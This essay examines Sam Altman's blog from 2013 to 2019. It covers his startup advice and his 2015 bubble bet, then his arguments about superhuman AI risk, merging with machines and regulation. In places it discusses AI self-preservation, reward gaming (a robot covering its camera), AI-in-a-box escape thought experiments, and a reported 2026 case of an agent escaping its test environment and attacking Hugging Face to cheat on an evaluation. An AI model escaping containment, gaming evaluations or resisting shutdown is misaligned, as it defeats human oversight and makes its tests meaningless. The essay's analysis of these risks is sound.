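# Sam Altman's blog during the Y Combinator years, 2013 to early 2019

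## What was Altman's blog, and what did it tell founders?

Sam Altman is an American investor and entrepreneur, best known as the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2013 he was 28 and a partner at Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley startup accelerator that gives new companies a small investment and a few months of advice in return for a share of ownership. He had first come to YC as a founder in 2005, when his location-sharing company Loopt joined its first group of startups. Paul Graham, the programmer and essayist who founded YC with Jessica Livingston and others, made him president in early 2014. Altman left that role in March 2019 to work full time at OpenAI.

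During those years, Altman kept a plain personal blog at blog.samaltman.com, hosted on Posthaven, a paid blogging service. When the computer scientist Alan Kay wanted to comment on a post about net neutrality in 2017, he found no comment button and sent an email, which Altman pasted below the post. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, hosts a dated archive with 86 posts from 20 June 2013 to 24 January 2019, and its numbering leaves room for about a dozen older ones. Altman wrote 28 of the 86 in 2014, the year he took over YC, and only three in 2018. He considered blogging a marginal use of his time, and said he had started because he was bad at writing and saw no way to improve except practice. He was still posting there in October 2025, long after leaving YC, when he wrote about OpenAI's video app Sora.

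In most of the posts, Altman advised founders or investors on matters such as hiring, raising money and how much stock to give employees. In others, he used a spreadsheet to work out whether Uber would cost him less than his Tesla Roadster, worried about laboratory-made flu viruses, and wrote about bitcoin, San Francisco housing prices and the rise of the Chinese economy. A handful of posts are about superhuman AI, its regulation and the sharing of wealth from automation.

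Altman's blog is easy to confuse with YC's company blog, where YC announced its study of basic income. Altman also wrote pieces for other publishers and later copied them to his own site. *The Merge*, his 2017 essay on the joining of people and machines, came out on Medium, and he wrote *Why Silicon Valley Works* for the Financial Times.

### From project to company

YC's business explains a good deal about the advice. In his 2017 annual letter, Altman wrote that YC invested $120,000 for 7 percent of each company, which implies a value of about $1.7 million. YC took about 125 companies twice a year, worked closely with them for three months and stayed in looser touch afterwards. By the start of 2017 it had funded 1,470, including Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe. In *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations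 with Tyler, Altman said that most venture capitalists want to find companies that will succeed with or without them, while YC brought about companies that would not otherwise have existed.

Altman spread his advice over dozens of posts, but it forms a single argument, most of which he summarized in *Startup advice, briefly* (20 February 2015).

Altman's advice to founders starts before they have a company. Founders who think of themselves as running a company feel pressure to have a respectable idea, and they start spending time on lawyers and conferences. Nobody expects much of a project, so its maker can spend months on an idea that sounds silly. Altman valued such ideas because many great companies had looked like bad ones at the start. In *Projects and Companies* (August 2015), he pointed to Google and Yahoo, which began as graduate students' projects, and to Airbnb, whose founders needed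 money for rent. He admitted that he used to take slight offence when people called his own startup a project, even after it had raised $5 million. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they leave out the side projects that went nowhere. A YC experiment gives somewhat better support for having the idea first. YC once funded promising founders who did not yet have an idea, and as far as Altman could recall in 2020, every one of those companies failed.

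Altman told founders that a product a small number of people love is a better start than one many people quite like, a point he credited to Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail and a colleague at YC. In *Before Growth* (January 2016), Altman told founders to ask whether any users loved the product enough to recommend it unprompted. Until some did, he thought founders were generally better off without a growth target, because they would meet it with marketing tricks and end up with a vague product.

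Altman had explained the underlying arithmetic in *The Only Way to Grow Huge* (December 2013). Startups measure growth as a percentage of the previous month. At 10 percent a month, a product with 1,000 users needs 100 new ones, which advertising can bring in. With ten million users, it needs a million new ones every month, and advertising for them eventually costs more than any budget can cover. Recommendations can keep pace because the number of people making them grows along with the target.

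*Before Growth* partly corrected Altman's own teaching. Eleven months earlier, he had told founders to obsess about their growth rate and never stop, and YC constantly gave its startups the same message. By 2016 he thought Silicon Valley had taken it to an unhealthy extreme, with startups setting weekly targets before they knew what they wanted to build. He still wanted growth above all else, but only after the product had passed Buchheit's test.

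Many companies stalled soon after leaving YC. In *The Post-YC Slump* (August 2015), Altman wrote that at the end of a typical batch, the partners believed about a quarter of the startups were on a path that could make them worth billions. Only a handful got there. Growth that had been exponential during the programme went flat a few months later. Altman blamed "fake work", above all raising money and seeking personal publicity. He guessed, without giving figures, that the number of successful startups would probably double if founders just kept working as they had at YC. He also gave a more ordinary explanation: a very small startup with a bad product can grow for some months through its founders' sheer effort, until the numbers get too large. If that accounts for most of the slump, the partners' estimate was too generous, and discipline would have saved few of those companies.

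Growth also has to pay for itself, which depends on unit economics, the profit or loss on each customer. A customer who brings in $5 a month after costs and stays for 20 months is worth $100. If the company spends $150 on advertising and discounts to win each one, it loses $50 per customer, and doubling the number of customers doubles the loss. In *Unit Economics* (September 2015), Altman complained that he had never seen investors so willing to back companies whose own figures showed they would probably always lose money. Founders' excuses included claims that customers would never leave and that robots would one day replace the staff. He did not object to losses as such. A company that burns $2 million a month with $100 million in the bank has 50 months to fix its problems, while one that burns $1 million a month with $3 million left has three. Making a product users love helps here too,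 because a user who arrives on a friend's recommendation costs next to nothing to win.

The last and least intuitive step in Altman's argument was that a hard company, one that needs new science or difficult engineering, can be easier to build than an easy one, because talented people want to join something that matters. He made the case in *Hard Tech is Back* (March 2016), as General Motors was buying Cruise, a self-driving car startup that YC had backed in 2014. His other evidence was that, of the four companies in YC's summer 2014 batch that had since raised the most money, three were in hard technology. This ranking is weak evidence because reactors and rockets need far more capital than photo apps, which favours them regardless of their prospects. Altman did act on the belief. In 2015 he broke his own rule against joining the boards of YC companies to become chairman of Helion, which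 works on nuclear fusion, and UPower, which worked on fission.

*How To Be Successful*, published on 24 January 2019, extended Altman's advice for companies to a whole career. Its 13 points begin with compound growth. A business that grows 50 percent a year is about 58 times as large after ten years, and Altman wanted people to choose work in which skill, reputation and contacts build up in the same way. He told readers to own things that gain value instead of living from a salary, and to work very hard, especially early on. He also told them to believe in themselves almost to the point of delusion, but to balance this by listening to criticism.

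This advice suits investors better than it suits most readers. *Black Swan Seed Rounds* (July 2014) looks back on about 40 startups Altman had invested in before he joined YC full time, five of which had grown roughly a hundredfold or more. An investor with equal stakes in all 40 would get back more than twelve times the total outlay from those five, even if the other 35 were worth nothing. A founder has a stake in only one of the 40, and Altman told founders to keep at it for ten years. He conceded some of this in 2019, when he wrote that refusing the long hours was perfectly rational and that he would not have got where he was had he not been born very lucky. But he based the lesson about self-belief on the most successful people he knew, and did not report how confident the people who failed had been.

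### The bubble bet

On 24 March 2015 Altman put numbers on his optimism about startups. He had written in September 2013 and June 2014 that a startup bubble might be starting, but in *Bubble talk* he said he was tired of investors and journalists claiming there was one. He offered a bet to the first venture capitalist who would take it, with the loser giving $100,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. CNNMoney (2015) reported the offer the next day. To win, Altman had to be right about all three groups of companies covered by the bet.

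| Companies | Value in March 2015 | Needed on 1 January 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Palantir, Airbnb, Dropbox, Pinterest, SpaceX | about $100 billion | $200 billion | missed by $30 to $40 billion |
| Stripe, Zenefits, Instacart, Mixpanel, Teespring, Optimizely, Coinbase, Docker, Weebly | about $9 billion | $27 billion | met |
| YC's Winter 2015 batch | close to $0 | $3 billion | met |

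The starting values are Altman's. Mattermark, a company that tracked startups, checked the bet about a year in and put the starting values at $96 billion for the six large companies and $9.1 billion for the nine smaller ones.

Altman wrote rules for valuing private companies. A company's last funding round would count only if its investors had a liquidation preference of at most one times their money. Such a preference lets investors take their money out before other shareholders when a company is sold. Investors who can take out double will agree to a high share price for what is closer to a loan, which makes the company look more valuable than it is. That November, in *The Tech Bust of 2015*, Altman described a deal that guaranteed investors the first two times their money and capped them at three. He thought this disguised debt, rather than general euphoria, explained the startling prices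 of some late-stage startups.

Michael de la Maza of Techstars, another accelerator, took the bet and won, so Altman owed the $100,000. Business Insider (2020) reported that Altman had easily met his targets for the two younger groups but clearly missed the one for the six large companies, which by then were worth some $160 to $170 billion. In December 2020, The Hustle's *What tiny market today will be worth trillions in the future?* judged that his prediction for the six was off by only a few months.

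De la Maza's win did not show that there had been a bubble. The six companies' value had risen by well over half, or about 10 to 12 percent a year, but Altman needed about 16 percent. He also needed all three results to win, which was hard. If each had independently had an 80 percent chance, he would have won only about half the time. However, the bet measured company valuations rather than investor returns, which favored Altman. A startup that raises a billion dollars becomes worth about a billion more on paper, though its earlier shareholders have gained nothing.

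Weinberger (2015) reported in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in* that Altman had told an Airbnb conference that cheap credit had inflated a "mega-bubble" across the whole economy, and that the technology sector was a small worry by comparison. In *Bubble talk*, Altman had written that he would most likely lose his bet if the economy collapsed in 2018 or 2019. It didn't collapse in those years, but he still lost. In 2020 he told Business Insider that he no longer felt as strongly that the talk of a bubble was wrong.

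### Politics and free speech

Politics took up much of the blog from the middle of 2016. In June Altman wrote that Donald Trump was right about some big problems, including slow growth, but irresponsible in the way dictators are. In October he endorsed Hillary Clinton but refused to cut YC's ties with Peter Thiel, a part-time partner who supported Trump. The next January he urged technology workers to press their employers to oppose Trump's travel ban, and in February he published what 100 Trump voters had told him, warning that it was not a poll. *E Pur Si Muove*, published on 14 December 2017 and named after Galileo's legendary words "and yet it moves", got him into difficulty. Altman wrote that he had felt more comfortable discussing controversial ideas in Beijing than in San Francisco. He argued that nobody can tell in advance which odd ideas will prove right, so a society that wants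 new ideas must put up with bad ones. This might mean, he wrote, letting people disparage gay people so that they could also say new things about physics. Two days later, in *A Clarification*, he restated the objection that this asked laboratories to tolerate brilliant homophobes for the sake of progress, and answered that he had put the point badly. He wrote that laboratories do better without such people and are right not to hire them, but that society as a whole has to allow unpopular opinions, because the claim that it was all right to be gay had once been heresy too. This answers the objection about laboratories but does not settle which speech a society should refuse to allow, and Altman admitted that he found that line really hard to draw.

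## Why did Altman think superhuman machines could end humanity, and why did he turn to merging with them?

In *AI*, posted on 19 February 2014, Altman wrote that artificial intelligence "likely won't work", though he added that this was a safe thing to write about any new technology. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, had already disappointed people once, and computer science professors mentioned the field with a smirk. Altman thought the pessimism had gone too far, and that a machine with general intelligence would be the biggest development in technology ever if it worked. He was hopeful mainly because of an idea he credited to Andrew Ng, who had worked on Google's AI. The idea was that the brain may learn everything with a single algorithm, since the part that handles hearing can also learn to handle sight. Whoever found that algorithm would not have to program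 each skill separately.

Altman was confident that programs would do specific complex tasks very well. He was most puzzled by how a program could have desires and decide for itself to learn to drive or write a novel. He also wondered whether people should want such programs at all. The best outcome he could think of was that computers would get really good at doing and humans really good at thinking. That division depends on computers staying uncreative, but he had just written that creativity would probably emerge from learning.

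### The argument of February 2015

A year later, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published on 25 February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for machines more intelligent than people, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He avoided the word "artificial" because it suggested something not real or not very good. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published on 2 March, he asked governments to regulate the technology.

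He would not say when SMI would arrive, only that it very likely would at some point. He thought such a machine could end humanity without hating anyone, because most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could use resources that people are using now. Altman compared this to hand washing, in which people kill bacteria without ill will, because the bacteria are in the way.

A program's fitness function is the quantity it is designed to optimise. Altman expected that somebody would eventually give a program the fitness function "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, survival would be a useful subgoal for many other purposes, because a program cannot finish a task after someone switches it off. Programs also often satisfy their fitness functions in ways nobody predicted, as Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab. For example, a robot that scores points whenever its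 camera sees no dirt can cover the camera instead of cleaning the room.

This meant Altman no longer needed to answer his 2014 question. A machine without desires of its own can still be dangerous if a person gives it a goal and it pursues that goal in a way the person did not foresee.

Altman gave too little support for the step from "could use our resources" to "wipes us out". A program with a small, bounded task would gain little from seizing vast resources, and a machine with more to gain would still have to be powerful enough to succeed. Altman thought a machine could gain that power quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a program is better at making the next. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", but allowed in the same sentence that it might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice.

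Altman aimed much of the post at people who agreed that SMI would be dangerous but thought it impossible or very far off, which he called "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a program masters something like chess. He argued that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet do vastly more, so a small change might matter a great deal. He conceded that forty years of progress since the video game Pong had brought little advance in learning or creativity, and concluded that researchers might be one algorithm away or completely off track. That uncertainty is enough to justify preparing for SMI, but not a reason to expect it soon. On 3 March he followed up with *Technology predictions*, a list of experts who had dismissed X-rays, moon landings and nuclear energy. The last entry, which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015,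 dismissed superhuman machine intelligence. The entry just above it differs from the others because it came from enthusiasts, who had wrongly predicted that bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014.

Altman recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He did not list what he took from it, but Bostrom also argued that a machine with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, and that it could be lethal without malice. These ideas were older than the book. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) noted that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly been confined to conference papers (such as one by Omohundro in 2008), edited volumes and journalism. Brundage found Bostrom clearer and more rigorous than any of it.

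Altman himself relied more on evolution. If humans were no longer the fittest species, they might disappear, and in a sense this would be the system working as designed. He suggested that living things may always build machines that destroy them and then, for some reason, hide. This could answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations in so large a universe. The explanation depends on the hiding, since machines that merely replaced their makers should be just as easy to detect. Altman thought humanity might not survive SMI whatever people did, but wrote that, as a creature programmed to survive, "I feel we should fight it."

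That June, Altman told the audience at an Airbnb conference that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Galef (2015) reported both this line and Altman's remark that he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research.

### Two calculations

To explain his fear of a sudden leap, Altman wrote in part 1 that progress in machine intelligence is a "double exponential function", because programs and computing power both improve exponentially and self-improving software will too. He used the phrase again in 2017 to describe the combination of better hardware and a growing number of AI researchers.

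Multiplying two exponentials gives a faster exponential, not a double exponential. Suppose computers become twice as fast every two years, and programs become twice as efficient every two years. After ten years each has improved 32-fold, and the combination has improved 32 × 32 = 1,024-fold, the same as a single quantity that doubles every year. In general, e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t), so the doubling time is shorter but still constant.

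A true double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), has an exponential in its exponent, so its growth rate also grows exponentially. For example, a quantity might double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. After five years it would have doubled 31 times and be about two billion times as large, compared with 32 times as large if it had doubled once a year.

The factors Altman cited could produce such a curve if they increased the rate of progress. If each additional researcher adds the same amount to the yearly percentage gain, and the number of researchers grows exponentially, then the percentage gain does too. Software that speeds up its own improvement might have an even stronger effect. But if discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out, the extra effort may only keep the rate steady. Altman gave no evidence on whether the rate would rise or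 hold steady. A weaker form of his practical warning still holds, because ordinary exponential growth can also surprise people. A machine that starts with a thousandth of some human ability and doubles it every year needs about ten years to catch up, and it makes about half of that progress in the last year.

The other calculation is in a footnote to part 2, where Altman suggested how readers might guess the arrival date. He assumed that a human brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), and that each neuron fires an average of five times per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, which he left to the reader, gives about 500 trillion synaptic events per second.

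If each event takes one arithmetic operation, a good graphics chip of 2015, which performed very roughly 5 trillion operations a second, had about a hundredth of the required speed. A single leading AI chip of 2026 exceeds the required speed, performing more than a quadrillion operations a second, though on less precise numbers.

One operation per event is a generous assumption. If the timing and chemistry of a synapse matter, and imitating one event takes a thousand operations, the job needs hundreds of 2026 chips. Memory, which Altman also mentioned, is a problem even at one operation per event. At one byte per synapse, the connections fill 100 terabytes, and a 2026 chip holds a few hundred gigabytes, so just storing them takes several hundred chips.

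Hardware that matches a brain is also useless without the right program, and Altman's footnote was more perceptive about programs than about hardware. Neural networks that captioned photographs and learning systems that mastered unfamiliar video games had both done better than he expected. He thought the weak point was unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, and that it was probably critical. The language models behind ChatGPT later got most of their ability from predicting the next word in unlabelled text. He was less accurate about timing. In March 2015 he thought SMI was probably still decades away, but ten years later he wrote that humanity was close to building it.

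### From fighting to joining

Altman was already considering a merge with machines in 2015, when he wrote that "we should fight it". In the last of the five proposals in part 2, he asked for a long-term plan for living with SMI. He wrote that the most optimistic version seemed to be some form of "the human/machine merge", but added that nobody had to work it out that day. By the time he published *The Merge* on 7 December 2017, he had spent two years working on OpenAI, and merging had become his main proposal.

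Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. They used to call this the singularity, a word he found misleading because it implied a single moment. He thought the merge would be gradual and had begun a few years earlier. He wrote that phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He had become badly addicted to the internet himself and could still "wistfully remember" having an attention span. In his view, people and algorithms were now shaping each other, and the merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

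He thought it probably could not be stopped, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. That claim gives no date, so nobody can refute it, and it is little help to anyone deciding what to permit in the next twenty years. Physics presumably allows human cloning, yet no one is known to have cloned a person in the decades since Dolly the sheep.

In 2017 Altman argued for merging on the grounds that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. Humans and superhuman AI would be two such species, so he thought it would be better to have "one team" whose members all care about each other. Otherwise humanity might serve only as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. His view had changed since 2015, from wanting people to resist their replacement to wanting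 them to become part of whatever replaced them.

Altman assumes that the machines will want dominance. In Part 1 he gave a reason they might, which is that control over resources helps with most goals, but this depends on which goals people build in and how well they do it. Merging does not remove the problem either, because a single powerful AI outside the merge could still compete with everyone inside it, and might win because no slow biological brain would hold it back. Belonging to one species also doesn't make people cooperate, as the history of human wars shows.

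Altman's own example of the merge counts against his argument here. A person who is always on a feed is closely tied to its algorithm, but their interests still conflict, because the algorithm serves the company that runs it. Altman said he found the feed very hard to resist. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he posted on 10 June 2025, he described the same feeds as misaligned AI because they exploit short-term impulses that conflict with what people want in the long run. An implant that worked like a feed would be worse than a phone, because its owner couldn't leave it in another room.

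Alex Hudson, who replied to *The Merge* on his own blog in 2017, denied that the merge had begun. He argued that using a technology, or deferring to one, was not merging with it. His examples were measuring gaps with a laser instead of a tape, and trusting a calculator for sums one could not do by hand. If tool use counted, he wrote, the merge had already started in crows. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the best case for the opposite view. It argues that writing changed how people think by letting them look at a thought and build on it, and that earphones that filter street noise in real time already edit what their wearer hears. On this view, brain interfaces are a further step in the same process.

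Both can be right, because Altman's essay uses "merge" in two senses. In the loose sense, people depend on machines and machines influence them. That merge began long ago and may well be unstoppable, but it offers no protection against a rival superintelligence. Protection would require machines that raised human ability to somewhere near the AI's own, which nobody had in 2017. Altman used the first kind of merge as evidence that the second was under way.

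Hudson proposed watching for technical progress made with "humans out of the loop", such as AI that discovers new materials or gets more performance from existing chips. He noted that AI had not yet contributed much to writing software. By mid-2025, Altman had written that coding would never be the same. But progress without people is evidence of the older idea of the singularity, in which machines outpace people. It might give people a reason to want a merge, but it is little evidence that one is happening.

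### The charge of extinction

Other critics accept that a merge is possible but think it would itself be the disaster. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that Altman's way of avoiding human extinction would cause it. If people can join the AI's team only by becoming digital, the survivors would be a new species and *Homo sapiens* would be gone. In July 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres made much the same case in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, published in The Nation.

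Both pieces rely heavily on things Altman said outside *The Merge*. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He also said that in the "full-on-crazy version" people would upload their brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. He later signed up with Nectome, a startup that hopes to make this possible after death. *The Merge* mentions only electrodes and chatbots, so its critics are attacking the most extreme form of the idea, though one Altman plainly likes. Torres goes too far in writing that enslavement and elimination are Altman's own "best-case scenario", because he wanted a merge to prevent those outcomes.

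The more damaging objection concerns who gets to choose whether to merge. Torres doubts that billionaires who control the technology would share it with the poor, and Truthdig asks what would happen to people who refuse it. *Humanity's Next Leap* supports the technology but also worries that people may not be able to opt out, as they should be. Altman's essay has no answer to these concerns. If safety requires humans and machines to form one team, people who decline to merge are left out of it.

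Torres also sees the merge in everyday life, in students who hand their thinking to chatbots. Two-thirds of Torres's 350 students raised their hands when asked whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used AI to write a whole assignment. A few well-known offenders could account for every hand, so this may not show that the practice was common. Torres has stronger evidence on companionship, from a Common Sense Media study in which 72 percent of American teenagers used AI for company. Altman's passing remark about befriending a chatbot has turned out to be one of his better forecasts, while his 2014 hope that machines would do the work while people did the thinking has fared worse.

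### The merge since 2025

By the time of *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman believed that "the takeoff has started" but no longer sounded alarmed. He wrote that the merge "happens slowly" and that wonders soon become routine. Exponential progress, he said, always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but it is one smooth curve. This is a fair description of an ordinary exponential, which has the same shape from every point along it, but not of the double exponential in his earlier essays, whose growth rate itself increases. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark in the same essay that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process he had feared in 2015.

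He now wanted researchers first to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He wrote of brain interfaces that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". This is a large retreat from 2017. If most people can carry on much as before, humanity's safety now depends on alignment rather than on merging.

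In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be. Altman had once shared this view of the default, writing in part 2 that SMI might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that this was "not the default case".

He has meanwhile put money and effort into literally merging people with machines. On 15 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it was backing a new developer of brain-computer interfaces, devices that let people control computers with their thoughts. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of the company's six founders, "in a personal capacity". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) put the funding round at $250 million or $252 million, depending on the report.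 Merge Labs hopes to exchange far more information with the brain by combining biology, devices and AI. OpenAI justified the investment mainly by saying that the interfaces would give people a more natural way to use AI, and did not mention conflict between species.

On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". Torres took this as an attempt to calm people frightened by layoffs. The post also undercuts Altman's 2017 argument for merging with machines, since a tool doesn't seek to be the dominant species and nobody needs to merge with it to avoid conflict.

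That July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on an internal evaluation. Within days, a podcast carried Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which he expected to be hugely positive. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an objection from Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, that the models had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Jackson's point counts against calling this the singularity, and the shutdown is evidence that people were still in control. But the danger Altman described in 2015 did not require machines with their own goals, and this agent was pursuing a task people had given it in a way they had not anticipated.

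## What regulation did Altman ask for in 2015, and what became of the idea?

On 2 March 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on the US government, and all other governments, to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He generally thought governments regulated technology too much, but he wanted "a lot more" regulation of AI. In *Policy for Growth and Innovation*, a slightly earlier list of seven ways to speed up the American economy, he complained that a new drug took an average of ten years and $2.5 billion to reach the market. He also wrote that four companies he worked with had at least partly left the country in 2014 because of US regulations.

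In the same post he suggested paying regulators with a form of equity in whatever they regulated, because they advanced their careers by refusing things. That incentive would be dangerous for SMI, because a regulator with a stake in a laboratory would gain from approving its work and lose no more than anyone else if that work ended in catastrophe.

### The five requests

Altman wanted a new agency to do the job because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community". He did not explain the remark, but presumably meant the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013. The agency would deal with people who misused machine intelligence, for instance to disrupt air traffic control, and with accidents in which SMI behaved unpredictably. His precedent for controlling private research was SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, which the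 government had classified.

Altman first asked for a way to observe progress. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training such a machine or already getting help from one. Companies could keep their methods secret but would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Altman expected governments to have more resources than any private company once they took SMI seriously. That has not happened, so these demonstrations matter more, because regulators have no comparable machines of their own to learn from.

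Second, he wanted safeguards "beyond a certain checkpoint", which he did not define. For example, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of the software's self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these measures would stop more than accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He pointed to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which someone plays a confined AI and tries to talk a guard into letting it out. If a person can do that, disconnecting the network gives little protection against a smarter machine that is allowed to talk to people.

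Third, the first SMI would have to follow three rules, discussed below. Fourth, governments would give plenty of research money to groups that complied, especially those working on safety. Fifth, there would be a long-term plan for living alongside SMI, ideally through the merge. VentureBeat noted the same day that Altman did not say when any of this should take effect. He admitted the proposals were not nearly specific enough and called them the beginning of a conversation.

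Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two essays, singling out "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". Amodei was then an AI researcher at the Chinese company Baidu. He later led research at OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group devoted to studying the dangers of superhuman AI, and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined OpenAI's board.

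### Three rules for the first machine

Under Altman's rules, the first SMI could not harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect other SMI in development but "take no action beyond detection". Apart from that, it should have no effect on the world.

Altman avoided a direct contradiction by exempting detection from the last rule, but the exemption is very large. To find a secret project, a machine would have to search other people's computers or watch what they buy and build. It would also have to tell someone, and its report would affect the world through what people did next. Altman's warning in part 1 about goals and resources applies to detection too, since a machine told to find every rival would do better with more sensors and computers.

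Detection would only warn people about a second SMI, and they would then have to stop the project themselves, perhaps in a hostile country. Altman did not say how they would do this. He also compared his first rule to Isaac Asimov's "zeroeth law", which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by inaction, to let humanity come to harm. A machine that obeyed the part about inaction would have to act against a dangerous rival, but Altman's second rule forbids this.

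The rules would also have removed most of the reason to build an SMI. An SMI with no effect on the world could not cure diseases or earn money, so its owners would be under constant pressure to loosen the rules. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to implement any of them and asked for research to begin immediately.

### Laptops or large laboratories

Whether an agency could enforce the scheme depends on what it takes to build SMI, and Altman gave two different answers within a few weeks. In *The Software Revolution*, an early 2015 essay mainly about jobs and power, he wrote that an AI able to end human life might require only a few hundred people in an office building, "with no equipment other than laptops". In part 2, he thought the builders were more likely to be very smart people with a lot of resources, and that US companies would probably be involved.

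If Altman was right in part 2, regulators could monitor large projects. These projects need investors, and he expected most venture firms and big companies to avoid breaking major laws. But if the work needs only laptops, an inspector could not tell a dangerous office from an ordinary one, and the rules would bind only groups that reported themselves.

Part 2 has been more accurate so far, because the most capable models need data centres full of specialised chips. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever relied on this in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) when they suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make international inspection workable. But they also wrote that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build each year and that the number of groups trying to build it was rising rapidly. If that continues, the world will move towards the laptop version,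 and an inspection scheme that works now could stop working.

Some readers objected in 2015 that regulation would give an advantage to whoever was willing to skirt it. One preferred that AI researchers set up their own regulator and then ask governments to give it power. Altman's remark about law-abiding investors partly answers the objection, but it does not cover a government or a rich individual who needs no investors. He also told people who feared that SMI would be developed abroad first that he did not think "a little bit of regulation" would cancel American companies' huge head start and density of talent. This is plausible for light rules, but rules strict enough to hold back a reckless laboratory would burden careful ones much more heavily.

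### From a letter to a laboratory

Altman first pursued the idea by planning an open letter to the US government on AI. According to Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened a later lawsuit, Altman contacted Musk in March 2015 about drafting the letter, and the two began looking for people to sign it. When Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, heard about the letter, Musk told him that regulation might speed AI up in the long run, because without it an AI might cause great harm and the public would demand a ban on the research.

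By 25 May, twelve weeks after part 2, Altman had another plan. In an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by the world through some sort of nonprofit. He added that the project would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

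Part 2 had asked governments only to watch AI and slow down the "bad guys", not to stop it, and the email gives no reason to think governments couldn't take these more limited steps. A new laboratory also adds another competitor to the race, so to justify starting one, Altman had to claim that his would be more careful than Google and would stay that way under pressure.

A month later he sent Musk a detailed plan, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Seven to ten people would set out to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when the right use was not obvious. The researchers would receive shares in YC's startups, so that their financial reward did not depend on what they built. Altman wanted to release the "regulation letter" only once the laboratory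 was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support it by then. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

In March Altman wanted rules for whoever built SMI, but by June he wanted to start building before asking for them. The letter may never have come out. Musk's lawyers wrote that it appeared in October 2015 with over 11,000 signatures, including Stephen Hawking's, but they seem to have confused it with a letter on research priorities that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had released that January.

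OpenAI was incorporated as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015 and announced three days later, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Brockman, formerly the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, committed to the project while Altman drove him home from an early dinner about it. In *Greg*, a 2017 post, Altman wrote that OpenAI would not have happened without him. Musk's lawyers later wrote the same about Musk, who gave more than $44 million.

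### Should AI be open?

At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI's work would probably surpass human intelligence, but that it would be open source, so anyone could use it. He said that if a "Dr. Evil" got hold of it, many other AIs would help stop him. Altman had already written in *The Software Revolution* that he hoped a good AI might stop a bad one.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered within a week in *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers all join the careful team and get well ahead. If that team publishes what it knows, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, so everyone has to move as fast as the most careless person.

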